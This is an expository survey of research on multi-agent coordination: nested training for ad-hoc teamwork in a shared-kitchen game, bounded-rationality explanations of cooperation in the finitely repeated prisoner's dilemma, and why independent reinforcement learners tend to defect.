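Biswas and colleagues used a kitchen divided between two cooks who can make any of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side, so neither cook can make one alone. The cooks have to settle on a salad without talking and deliver it within 40 steps. They play five episodes in a row together, which gives them a chance to learn about each other. The training has three stages:

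1. The designers write three level-0 cooks by hand. Each always makes the same salad, whatever its partner does.
2. Reinforcement learning produces ten level-1 partners, each of which trains with all three level-0 cooks.
3. The designers freeze the level-1 partners and train a level-2 agent against them, without telling it which one it is playing with.

The method approximates the I-POMDP, but it doesn't calculate a probability for each partner model. Instead, a neural network with a memory condenses the history of play hₜ into a short list of numbers zₜ. The agent chooses its next action from this summary and its current observation oₜ:

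zₜ = f(hₜ), aₜ ~ π(a | oₜ, zₜ)

### The theorem and its assumptions

Biswas and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no level learns a signalling convention. They define this as a joint plan that relies on an arbitrary protocol unrelated to the task and is incompatible with every other joint plan. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The level-0 policies are hand-designed and contain no signalling conventions.
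- Each learner trains with at least two lower-level policies, drawn with equal probability, and finds the policy with the highest average reward. There must also be some policy that is a best response to every one of them.
- The lower-level policies stay frozen while the learner trains.

Let Vⱼ(π) be the reward that policy π earns with partner j, and Vⱼ* the highest reward that any policy can earn with that partner. For k partners,

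(1/k) Σ Vⱼ(π) ≤ (1/k) Σ Vⱼ*

The two sides are equal only if π is a best response to every partner. The second assumption guarantees that such a policy exists, so the learner's policy must also be a best response to all of them. It therefore works with partners that use no private signals. A signalling convention works only with a partner that shares it, so the learner can't have adopted one. The same argument applies at each higher level.

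The result depends heavily on the definition, because a habit that confuses most strangers doesn't count if it is compatible with even one other plan. The Hanabi results also show why the second assumption matters. Cui and colleagues trained agents one level at a time, starting with a level-0 player without hidden signals and keeping the lower levels frozen. But each agent trained with only one partner and came to rely on that partner's habits. Freezing the lower levels does not prevent private conventions unless each agent also trains with a variety of partners.

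There may also be no single policy that is a best response to every partner, because an agent often needs time to learn who its partner is. In Loftin and Oliehoek's game with two unforgiving partners, no policy can earn the maximum with both. The new theorem therefore doesn't contradict their impossibility result.

The assumption about level 0 is the most restrictive in practice. Designers can write a level-0 cook for each salad because they know the recipes. But if they wrote level-0 agents for the grid meeting problem that go for the 15s, the higher levels would again go for the 15s too. Nested training can keep private signals out of the hierarchy, but it won't reliably supply a joint plan that level 0 lacks. Learned level-0 policies, like those in the augmented I-DID, might supply that plan, but they could also introduce private conventions.

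### Results in the kitchen

Biswas and colleagues tested their agents with new level-1 partners from separate training runs. They also applied nested training to five other architectures to separate its effect from that of the agent's design. The table shows how often each team delivered a salad.

| Architecture | How it keeps track of the partner | Trained with fixed partners | Nested training |
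|---|---|---|---|
| NestRL | Summary of the interaction so far | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | The same, plus practice at identifying partners | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | General memory of its observations | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | Predicts what the partner sees and does, with memory of one episode | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | Like LIAM, but with memory across episodes | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | Summary of the previous episode | 44% | 68% |

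With nested training, every architecture gained at least 19 percentage points, and NestRL's own architecture ranked only fourth. The training schedule therefore seems to matter more than the architecture. Each architecture had its own set of test partners, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. The researchers also compared results partner by partner and reported significant gains for four architectures, but not for PACE or LILI.

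The test favours nested training, because the new partners had the same kind of training as those the level-2 agents had practised with. It shows that practice with adaptive partners prepares an agent for new partners of the same kind. The result also holds in a second game, in which two agents must stand next to a fruit and pick it up at the same time. There, NestRL succeeded in 86% of episodes with new adaptive partners, compared with 58% for the best agent trained with fixed partners.

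Agents that learned together succeeded in every episode with their training partners, but in only 18.75% of episodes with new ones. Nested training reduced this drop from 81 percentage points to between 5 and 28, depending on the architecture. Co-trained agents often failed with new partners even when both had settled on the same salad, which suggests that they had also developed ways of making it that worked only with their training partners.

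### Waiting, leading and probing

The level-1 agents learned to wait. In 85.5% of episodes with a level-0 cook, they committed to a salad only after the cook had. The level-2 agents trained with these waiting partners and learned to lead. They committed first in 79.6% of episodes, and when they did, their partner's first ingredient matched their salad 84% of the time. Agents trained only with fixed partners committed first in 23% to 46% of episodes.

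Leading is riskier if the partner can't make every dish. Biswas and colleagues built a larger kitchen with six salads, where each partner could make only two of them. NestRL succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with 28% to 41% for the other architectures. Those architectures had trained only with fixed partners, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nested training.

In this kitchen, the level-2 agent often picked up an ingredient and held it while its partner reacted. The partner picked up an ingredient of its own after a median of 12 steps if it could use the agent's, and 29 if it couldn't. The agent was much better at choosing a suitable ingredient than at recovering from a wrong choice. Its first ingredient suited the partner in 87% of episodes. When it didn't, the agent switched 61% of the time, but only 21% of those episodes ended in a delivery.

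Similarly, GPT-6.1, an OpenAI language model with no training on the task, could lead a partner that was able to follow but was slow to work out what a less capable partner could do. It succeeded in 89% of episodes in the smaller kitchen, more than NestRL's 82%. In the larger one it succeeded in only 33%, although its success rate rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) proposes that agents learn a partner's capabilities over repeated encounters and reuse what they learn in later tasks.

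Probing can also help a team move to a better plan. Suppose two agents play the matching game for 20 rounds and the partner starts with B. An agent that follows with B earns 20. It could instead play A for four rounds to see whether the partner switches. If the partner switches for good, the agent earns 2 in each of the remaining 16 rounds, or 32 in total. If the partner doesn't switch, the agent returns to B and earns 16. Probing earns more on average if the chance that the partner will switch is above one quarter.

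*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains agents for this situation. Its level-0 agents come from self-play, and a program groups them into conventions according to how well they score together. Each level-1 agent trains with only some of these conventions, so it can adapt to some but not all. The level-2 agent then trains with both fixed and adaptive partners. When some conventions gave higher rewards than others, it did 10–50% better than earlier methods with adaptive partners and up to 5% worse with fixed ones. It did worse with fixed partners because it spent longer probing them. In a repeated matching game, it tried other actions for three to six rounds before giving in to a fixed partner, while most of the other agents gave in after one to three. The gain with adaptive partners was largest in a manufacturing task where agents trained by the older methods often got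 stuck, each waiting for the other to commit.

### Tests with people

People also adapt, but not necessarily as level-1 agents do, so Biswas and colleagues had 25 people play ten episodes with NestRL and ten with PACE. The teams delivered 79.6% of the salads with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Only teams with NestRL improved over the five episodes of a round. Participants also rated NestRL as more adaptive and felt less rushed with it. This is encouraging evidence that the benefit extends to human partners, but it comes from a small study of one simple game.

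In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) gave simulated partners human-like reaction delays and limits on perception. They report preliminary evidence from a spacecraft-landing game that these partners play more like people than unconstrained agents do. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) rewarded agents during training for influencing the team, so that the agents would discover good ways of working together and steer teammates towards them. In a test with 30 people, teams of two humans and one machine performed better with this method than with competing methods.

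### When partners want different things

The kitchen experiments assume that both cooks want the same thing. Biswas and colleagues paid participants a bonus for each round in which the team delivered all five salads. Real partners may have preferences that the score leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who prefers to make tomato soup even though onion soup is more efficient. An agent trained by fictitious co-play had practised only with partners that made onion soup, and it spoiled the person's plan.

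Taylor-Davies and colleagues studied agents that may have no goal in common. In one of their games, two agents earn 1 each if they meet in a corner that both of them value, while either can earn 0.2 by going to the centre alone. An agent should head for a corner only if it thinks the chance of being joined there is above one fifth. Their method first learns how to reach each goal by imitating recorded behaviour, then uses reinforcement learning to decide which goal to pursue with the current partner. Agents trained this way earned more than those using the comparison methods in both test games. Adding a component that predicts the partner's actions helped more when the agent had less direct information about the partner's goals.

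In this game, agents can choose whether to cooperate, but those with a shared goal gain nothing by refusing to. In a social dilemma, agents can gain by defecting, so nested training could teach them to defect. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with level-0 partners that always cooperate or always defect, the best response is to defect every time. Level-1 agents would learn to do this, and so would level-2 agents trained against them. Cooperating can be the better strategy only if the training pool includes partners whose later moves depend on how the agent treats them.

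## Can limits on memory and computation make cooperation rational?

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can make cooperation worthwhile by punishing defection in later rounds. But if everyone knows which round is the last, perfectly rational players defect throughout. Players with limited memory or computing power can sometimes do better, because they can't keep track of the last round or because tracking it takes more effort than it's worth. Such limits can also destroy cooperation, since punishing a partner takes memory.

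### How a known ending undoes cooperation

Suppose two players will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly N times. As before, each player gets 2 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In round N, there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. In round N − 1, both know that they will defect in the next round whatever they do now. Cooperating can't earn them anything later, so they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. Over 100 rounds, each player gets 100 points instead of the 200 they would get if both always cooperated.

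In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) found this result disturbing because people in many experiments cooperate for at least part of the game and earn more than the theory predicts.

Backward induction requires the number of rounds to be common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a very small departure from this assumption makes cooperation possible. Backward induction also assumes that players can carry out any strategy, however complicated. In his survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Abraham Neyman notes that the number of strategies for a 100-round game has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

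### Counting to the last round

One way to model limited memory is to have each player choose a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the partner's action determines which state comes next. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that grim trigger and tit-for-tat need two states each. Grim trigger starts in a cooperative state and moves permanently to a defecting state if the partner ever defects. Tit-for-tat has the same two states but returns to the cooperative state as soon as the partner cooperates.

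Suppose the partner plays grim trigger in a five-round game. The best reply is to cooperate four times and then defect. The partner cooperates in every round, so its actions don't reveal how many rounds have passed, and the player's machine has to count them. It needs a separate state for each of the four cooperative rounds and a fifth for the defection. If it reused a cooperative state, it would repeat the same loop and never defect.

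| First defection | Player's total payoff | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Round 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Round 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Round 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Round 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Never | 10 | 1 |

Against grim trigger in a five-round game, a player with at most four states can't earn more than 10, which is also what grim trigger earns against itself. So if both players may use between two and four states, a pair of grim triggers is an equilibrium. In a game of N rounds, full cooperation earns 2N, and a player who first defects in round k earns N + k + 1. Only a first defection in round N earns more than full cooperation, and it takes N states. Cooperation in every round is therefore an equilibrium if the limit is at least two states but less than N. According to the University of Illinois' lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity*, the same limits make tit-for-tat an equilibrium.

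Cooperation can be rational even when only one player is limited. In a 100-round game, suppose an unlimited player cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects, but switches to defection earlier if the partner defects. A partner that foresees this would like to defect first, in round 99. But a partner with at most 97 states can't count that far, and any earlier defection it can manage would earn it no more than continuing to cooperate. The unlimited player scores 201 points and the limited one 198, far more than the 100 each that perfect reasoners get.

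### When the machines can count

Cooperation can survive even if the machines have many more states than the game has rounds. This is the main result of Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*. For any whole number k, take a game that is long enough, and let m₁ and m₂ be the largest numbers of states that the two players may use. If both limits satisfy

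N^(1/k) ≤ m ≤ Nᵏ

then there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of what mutual cooperation pays. If k is 10 and a million rounds is long enough, the limits can be anywhere from 4 states to 10⁶⁰.

Machines this large could easily count the rounds, so the equilibrium has to fill their memory with something else. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (2021), Rubinstein describes Neyman's solution as a kind of password. The machines use up their states on an opening sequence of actions, leaving too few to identify the best moment to defect.

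Papadimitriou and Yannakakis used a similar idea in 1994. The University of Illinois slides outline their construction:

1. Each player chooses a "business card", which is a sequence of actions, and plays it in the opening rounds.
2. The players use the next few rounds to even out any difference in their scores.
3. They cooperate for a while.
4. Each plays a sequence that combines both cards, to prove that it still remembers the other's card.
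5. They repeat the last two steps until the game ends. If either makes a mistake, the other defects from then on.

With ten actions on a card, there are 1,024 possible cards. A machine needs separate states for each card to give the right answer later. If the card is long enough, the machine has no states left to count how many times the players have repeated the steps.

This works as long as the number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. Neyman's survey also proves that with exponentially many states, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as for unlimited players. A machine with one state for every possible history of the partner's actions can carry out any strategy. For five rounds that takes 31 states, so players allowed 31 or more defect in every round.

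These numbers of states are small for a computer. A program can count a million rounds with 20 bits of memory, and 10⁶⁰ states correspond to about 200 bits. In a 100-round game, a program with a few hundred bits can store everything that both players have done. The limit therefore matters only for very simple agents or very long games. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017) cites a related result that cooperation is sustainable if and only if, for one of the players, the length of the shortest program that carries out the strategy is substantially smaller than the number of rounds.

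Cooperation that uses passwords to exhaust a machine's memory is also fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that any noise will make it collapse, since one misread action looks like a wrong answer. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, add that these strategies are too complex to explain why people cooperate.

### When every state has a price

A hard limit lets players use every state below it without penalty. Rubinstein's 1986 paper instead assumes that players want to avoid maintaining extra states, and reaches a result much less favourable to cooperation. The game in this model has no last round. Players care first about their long-run average payoff, and if two machines earn the same, they prefer the one with fewer states.

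Without such costs, two grim triggers would sustain cooperation forever. But if neither player ever defects, neither machine uses its punishment state. Each player can drop this state without losing anything, which leaves a machine that always cooperates. The partner can then exploit it by always defecting. Tit-for-tat fails for the same reason. Rubinstein compares the unused state to social institutions that people neglect or discard if they don't use them regularly.

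Rubinstein also requires each player's machine to remain the best choice at every stage of the game. Under this requirement, called semi-perfect equilibrium, steady mutual cooperation is impossible. The players either always defect or eventually settle into a cycle in which they exploit each other in turn. If they alternate, each averages 1.5. The cycle lasts because both machines keep using all their states. The state in which a player defects and earns 3 is also the threat, because the machine stays in it until the partner cooperates.

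Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, require only that the machines be best replies at the start of the game. Cooperation is then possible again if the players begin by defecting. These defections give each player a reason to keep the states its machine needs for punishment. All equilibrium payoffs in their model come from mixing mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or from mixing the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other.

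Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, calculated how high the cost can be before cooperation breaks down. Their players subtract a fixed cost for each state from their average payoff. Suppose both machines defect N times and then cooperate forever, and that any wrong move sends them back to the start. With the payoffs used here, this is an equilibrium if the cost per state is at most

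g(N) = (N − 1) / (N(N + 1))

Cooperation needs at least two opening defections. With only one, a player who always defects would alternate between payoffs of 1 and 3, matching the cooperative machine's average of 2 with a simpler machine. With two, that player would repeatedly get 1, 1 and 3, averaging 5/3. The cooperative machine then averages 1/3 more per round but needs two extra states, so it is worth having if each state reduces the payoff by no more than 1/6. Three opening defections give the same threshold, and longer openings give lower ones.

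| Behaviour of both players | States per machine | Average payoff | Highest cost per state at which it is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | No limit |
| Grim trigger or tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Two opening defections, then cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1/6 |
| Taking turns to exploit each other | 2 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

When memory has a moderate cost, players may still be able to take turns even though they can no longer sustain full cooperation. Muhammad and Joseph prove that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the cost exceeds 1 per state.

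These results depend on the definitions of complexity and stability. Muhammad and Joseph recount that Banks and Sundaram (1990) included the transitions between states in their measure of complexity and found that players then defect in every round. Binmore and Samuelson (1992) studied which strategies would survive evolution when simpler machines have a slight advantage. They concluded that the outcome must maximise the players' total payoff, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual cooperation.

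### When the last defection isn't worth the trouble

Players can also cooperate in a game with a known ending if they ignore very small gains. In the late 1970s, as Rubinstein recounts, the economist Roy Radner applied the idea of an approximate equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is almost a best response. If both players use grim trigger, the most either can gain by deviating is 1 point in the last round, which averages 0.01 per round over 100 rounds. Players who ignore gains of 0.01 per round or less can therefore cooperate throughout.

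This reasoning weakens towards the end of the game. With ten rounds left, the same point is worth 0.1 per remaining round. If players keep applying the same standard to the rounds that remain, they can sustain cooperation only until 99 rounds are left, which still allows 901 rounds of cooperation in a 1,000-round game.

Halpern and Pass explain why a player might pass up the last point: keeping track of the round takes effort. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 3 and defecting against a cooperator pays 5, so the last defection gains 2. Players discount later rounds by a factor δ between 0.5 and 1, and any strategy that uses memory costs at least α. For games of more than two rounds, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if

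α ≥ 2δᴺ

The right-hand side is the discounted value of defecting in round N. With δ at 0.9, it is about 0.70 in a ten-round game and 0.01 in a 50-round game. In a long game, even a tiny cost of memory is therefore enough to deter that defection. Without discounting, the last defection is worth 2 however long the game is, so the cost of memory must be at least 2.

Halpern and Pass count tit-for-tat as needing no memory, because each player receives the partner's previous move as an input. In Rubinstein's model, the same strategy needs two states, and players drop the state they don't use. The stability of tit-for-tat therefore depends partly on how the modeller counts memory.

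A player without memory could still defect at random and hope to do so in the last round. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, studies players who must follow a single rule throughout the game. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, grim trigger is an equilibrium for such players if there are at least three rounds. A first defection gains 1 in the last round and nothing in the second-last, but loses 1 in the third-last and more in earlier rounds. So a player who can't tell the rounds apart and occasionally defects will on average gain nothing in a three-round game and lose in a longer one.

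Halpern and Pass propose testing their explanation by showing players a counter with the number of rounds left. If the counter changes how people play, that would suggest that remembering the round takes mental effort. They note that competitive swimmers use counters to track their laps.

### A small chance that the partner reciprocates

Kreps and colleagues leave the players' memory and reasoning unlimited but make the players slightly unsure about each other. In their model, one player, Column, thinks there is a small probability δ that the other, Row, can only play tit-for-tat, and that otherwise Row is an ordinary selfish player. This enlarges the set of partners that Column considers, much as learned policies do in the augmented I-DID.

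Suppose δ is 10% and 100 rounds remain. Column can test Row by cooperating until Row defects, and then defecting for the rest of the game. If Row plays tit-for-tat, Column earns 1 more per round than from mutual defection, or 100 in total. If Row is selfish, the worst that can happen is that Row exploits Column once, which costs 1. The test is therefore worth at least

0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1

points more than mutual defection.

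If a selfish Row defects while Column is cooperating, it reveals that it isn't a tit-for-tat player. Both then know that they are selfish, and backward induction leads them to defect for the rest of the game. Row therefore gets at most 2 points more than from mutual defection, all in that one round. The proof by Kreps and colleagues shows that imitating tit-for-tat gets Row at least 3.8 points more in this example. So Row imitates tit-for-tat, which makes it worthwhile for Column to cooperate.

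Kreps and colleagues prove this for sequential equilibria, in which each player's plan is optimal at every point of the game, given beliefs that fit what has happened so far. If an equilibrium isn't worse for both players than some other sequential equilibrium, nobody defects as long as more than

3 + 8/δ

rounds remain. (The constants are for the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0.) With δ at 10%, this is 83 rounds, so in a 1,000-round game the players cooperate for more than 900 rounds. With δ at 1%, it is 803 rounds, which guarantees cooperation only in about the first 200. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in very long games even a tiny δ leads to cooperation most of the time. It is also too cautious. In an example where Column is certain that Row plays tit-for-tat, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although Column should defect only in the last one.

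Cooperation can occur even if Column doesn't have this doubt. If Column knows that Row is selfish, but Row isn't sure that Column knows, Row still imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because this gives Column a higher payoff. The same happens if Row knows that Column knows, but Column isn't sure that Row knows this. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation can continue until near the end of the game as long as Row's selfishness isn't common knowledge.

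Whether cooperation emerges depends on the kind of partner that Column considers possible. A partner that cooperates unconditionally would give Column no reason to cooperate, because it never punishes defection. Kreps and colleagues also examine partners that prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. If only one player might be like this, the selfish players defect throughout. If both might be, long cooperation is possible, but so is an equilibrium in which it never begins. By contrast, the possibility of a tit-for-tat partner leads to cooperation in every sequential equilibrium of a long enough game.

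Such doubts could arise within the population itself, as they do in the evolutionary model in Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it appeared to predict people's behaviour well.

### Which equilibrium the players reach

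Limited memory makes cooperation possible, but doesn't make it the only equilibrium. A machine that always defects needs just one state, and it is a best response to another machine that always defects. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that, as the game gets longer, the equilibria come to include almost every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself, provided the machines are large enough and at least one of them isn't exponentially large. In the prisoner's dilemma, these pairs include 1 each, 2 each, and 2.5 for one player with 1 for the other.

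As in the matching game, each bounded player therefore needs a reason to expect the other to choose the cooperative equilibrium. The password equilibria are especially demanding because the players must know in advance which procedure to follow.

In *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, Ho simulated the evolution of machines that at first defected frequently. The more successful machines reproduced, and the population came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when Ho penalised machines for their size, but not when the penalty was for switching between states. This fits Rubinstein's argument that players discard their means of punishment when extra states carry a penalty.

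Nachbar reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*. Cooperative strategies such as tit-for-tat had done very well in a simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Nachbar attributed their success to the simulation's restricted set of strategies, which allowed many cooperative equilibria but none in which everyone defected. In Nachbar's own simulations of a game with a known ending, partial cooperation could flourish for long periods, but defectors eventually exploited and eliminated it.

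## Why do selfish learners trained side by side usually defect?

Selfish learners usually defect because each one adjusts to what its partner is doing now, and a partner that hasn't learned to reciprocate gives it no reason to cooperate. Mutual tit-for-tat can be an equilibrium in a repeated game, but learners have to reach it from wherever they start, and most paths lead to defection.

### The pull towards defection

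In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting always earns exactly 1 more than cooperating. If the agent cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y, the agent's expected payoff is therefore

V = 1 + 2y − x

Raising an agent's probability of cooperating, x, lowers its expected payoff, V, at a rate of 1. A gradient learner repeatedly moves its policy in the direction that raises its expected payoff fastest, so it cooperates less and less until it always defects. With steps of 0.1, two agents that start at 50% stop cooperating after five steps. Each step an agent takes raises its own payoff by 0.1 and lowers its partner's by 0.2. Since both agents do this, each agent's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.

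Repetition can reverse the direction, but only with the right partner. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, describe a strategy by two probabilities: p is the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q is the chance after the partner defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly a player reciprocates. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who ignores what the partner does. If the agent cooperates more often, its partner does too, by r times as much. In this game, each extra act of cooperation costs the agent 1, and each one by the partner earns it 2. The long-run gain per extra act is therefore

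2r − 1

When r is 0, this is −1, as in the one-shot game. Cooperating more increases the learner's payoff only if the partner's r is above one half. If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, only one partner in eight meets this condition.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2021) simulated 100,000 pairs of learners in an equivalent game. The agents started with random strategies that depended on both players' last moves. Each agent repeatedly tried small changes to its strategy and kept any that earned it more against its partner's current strategy. Only about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When both agents started with a strategy of always defecting, they never moved away from mutual defection.

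These learners treat the partner's strategy as given. They don't try to influence what the partner learns, and their goals don't include the partner's payoff.

### A partner that keeps changing

Q-learning works reliably for a single agent because the environment follows fixed rules, so old experience remains valid. Claus and Boutilier (1998) point out in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* that Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to work when the partner is also learning. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

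Suppose the partner in the one-shot dilemma cooperates half the time, so defecting earns 2 on average and cooperating earns 1. Later the partner stops cooperating, and these values fall to 1 and 0. An agent that has kept defecting will have lowered its estimate for defecting to 1, but its estimate for cooperating may still be the old value of 1. The two actions then look equally good to the agent, although defecting still earns 1 more.

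Outdated estimates like this can even make learners cooperate by mistake. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed two Q-learners that start with identical, high estimates and repeatedly play a one-shot dilemma without remembering earlier rounds. When both defect, their estimate for defecting falls until cooperating looks better. They then cooperate until an occasional defection makes defecting look better again. In the dilemma used here, they can spend most of their time cooperating if they choose random actions less than about 29% of the time. Geng and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration, since defecting would have given a higher payoff throughout.

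Some learners never settle on a strategy. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), two agents playing matching pennies behaved chaotically when they didn't explore, but their strategies converged when they did.

### Missing the best outcome when interests agree

When a game has several equilibria, learners also have to reach a good one, and exploration can make this harder even if their interests agree. Claus and Boutilier showed this with the "climbing game", in which both agents receive the reward shown in the cell. The last column gives each action's average reward if the partner chooses at random, as it roughly does early in training.

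| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **Agent plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| **Agent plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

The partner's averages also favour C, so both agents start with C and get 5. The agent then discovers that B earns 6 against C, and once it switches, the partner discovers that B earns 7 against B. They stay at B because both would have to switch to A at the same time to get 11, and an agent that switches alone gets −30.

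In another of their games, two pairs of actions earn 10 and a safe pair earns 2, but agents that aim for different 10s receive a penalty. Against a partner that acts at random, the safe action earns more on average if the penalty is more than 8. With a penalty of 100, learners are almost certain to settle for 2. The level-1 agents in the grid avoided the corner for a similar reason when they expected their partner to pick any of its five moves at random.

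Claus and Boutilier state a theorem that learners like these, if they explore less and less over time, will almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. Agents that observed their partner's actions and learned the value of every pair of actions did only slightly better, because they still judged each action by its average value against the partner's past behaviour. In a preliminary test with a penalty of 10, agents that gave extra weight to each action's best possible reward always reached one of the outcomes worth 10. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a test and notes that many algorithms still get stuck at safer outcomes.

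### Dilemmas that unfold over many steps

In a matrix game, an agent cooperates or defects with a single move, but in a fishery, defection depends on how much an agent takes over many months rather than on any single catch. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "sequential social dilemma" for this kind of problem, where agents have to learn whole policies that amount to cooperating or defecting.

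*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) tested ordinary Q-learners in a simulated lake with 100 tons of fish and five agents. Each month, every agent asks for up to 50 tons, and the remaining fish then double, up to a maximum of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock fully recovers every month and each agent catches 120 tons in a year. After a million training steps, the Q-learners asked for an average of 48 tons each, so they emptied the lake in the first month and got 20 tons each. A version with 200 agents ended the same way.

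The training made restraint unusually hard to learn because the agents chose at random half the time. Even if all five had otherwise asked for 10 tons each, their random choices would have raised total requests to an average of 78 tons, when the lake can replace only 50. The lake would therefore have declined even if an agent held back.

### When two learners find their way to cooperation

Two Q-learners can learn to cooperate through a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov). A player using it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and defects otherwise. If both players use it and one defects once, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

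Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. A single defection earns T now and P in the next round, instead of R in both. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore an equilibrium, as long as exploration is rare, if

γ > (T − R) / (R − P)

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the discount factor γ would have to reach 1 to sustain this strategy. It is always below 1, so no agent is patient enough. If mutual cooperation yielded 2.5 instead of 2, a γ above one third would be enough. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that Q-learners always defected in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but their payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give the same threshold of 1, so their learners could never have sustained this strategy.

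Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that learners can reach win-stay, lose-shift even if they start by always defecting. The proof requires fairly high initial estimates for cooperating. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2.5, γ is 0.6, and the agents initially value cooperation at 3 after mutual defection and at 5 after mutual cooperation. They learn in three stages:

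1. Both keep defecting, so their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 2.5. When it drops below 3, both try cooperating.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 3.9.
3. When that estimate drops below 5, they cooperate after mutual cooperation too, and continue to do so.

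The agents switch together because they share a single table of estimates. If they learned separately, the first to try cooperating would probably meet a defector and get nothing. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the major limitation of their analysis, though they cite simulations in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time. With exploration, the theorem guarantees only that, with high probability, the agents reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating behaviour of stage 2. In their experiments, no pair cooperated at an exploration rate of 0.2.

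Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied separate learners that never stop exploring. Such agents keep moving between strategies, so the paper measures how much of their time they spend cooperating. An equilibrium should last longer if the best action is clearly better than the alternative, even in the situation where the gap is smallest. By this measure, win-stay, lose-shift outlasts defection if

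γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)])

where ε is the exploration rate. This condition is much harder to meet than the previous one. The table applies both to a dilemma in which T is 3, P is 1 and S is 0.

| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Patience needed for an equilibrium with rare exploration | Patience needed to outlast defection with 10% exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Above 1 (impossible) | Above 2.8 (impossible) |
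| 2.5 | Above 0.33 | Above 1.3 (impossible) |
| 2.8 | Above 0.11 | Above 0.85 |

Meylahn and Schäfer derived the formula from a rule of thumb, but it predicted their simulations well. They tested 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings for 200 million rounds each, and the formula's accuracy scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 out of 1. They left out very patient agents, whose behaviour didn't reliably settle within that time. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) also describes regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection, depending on patience and the learning rate.

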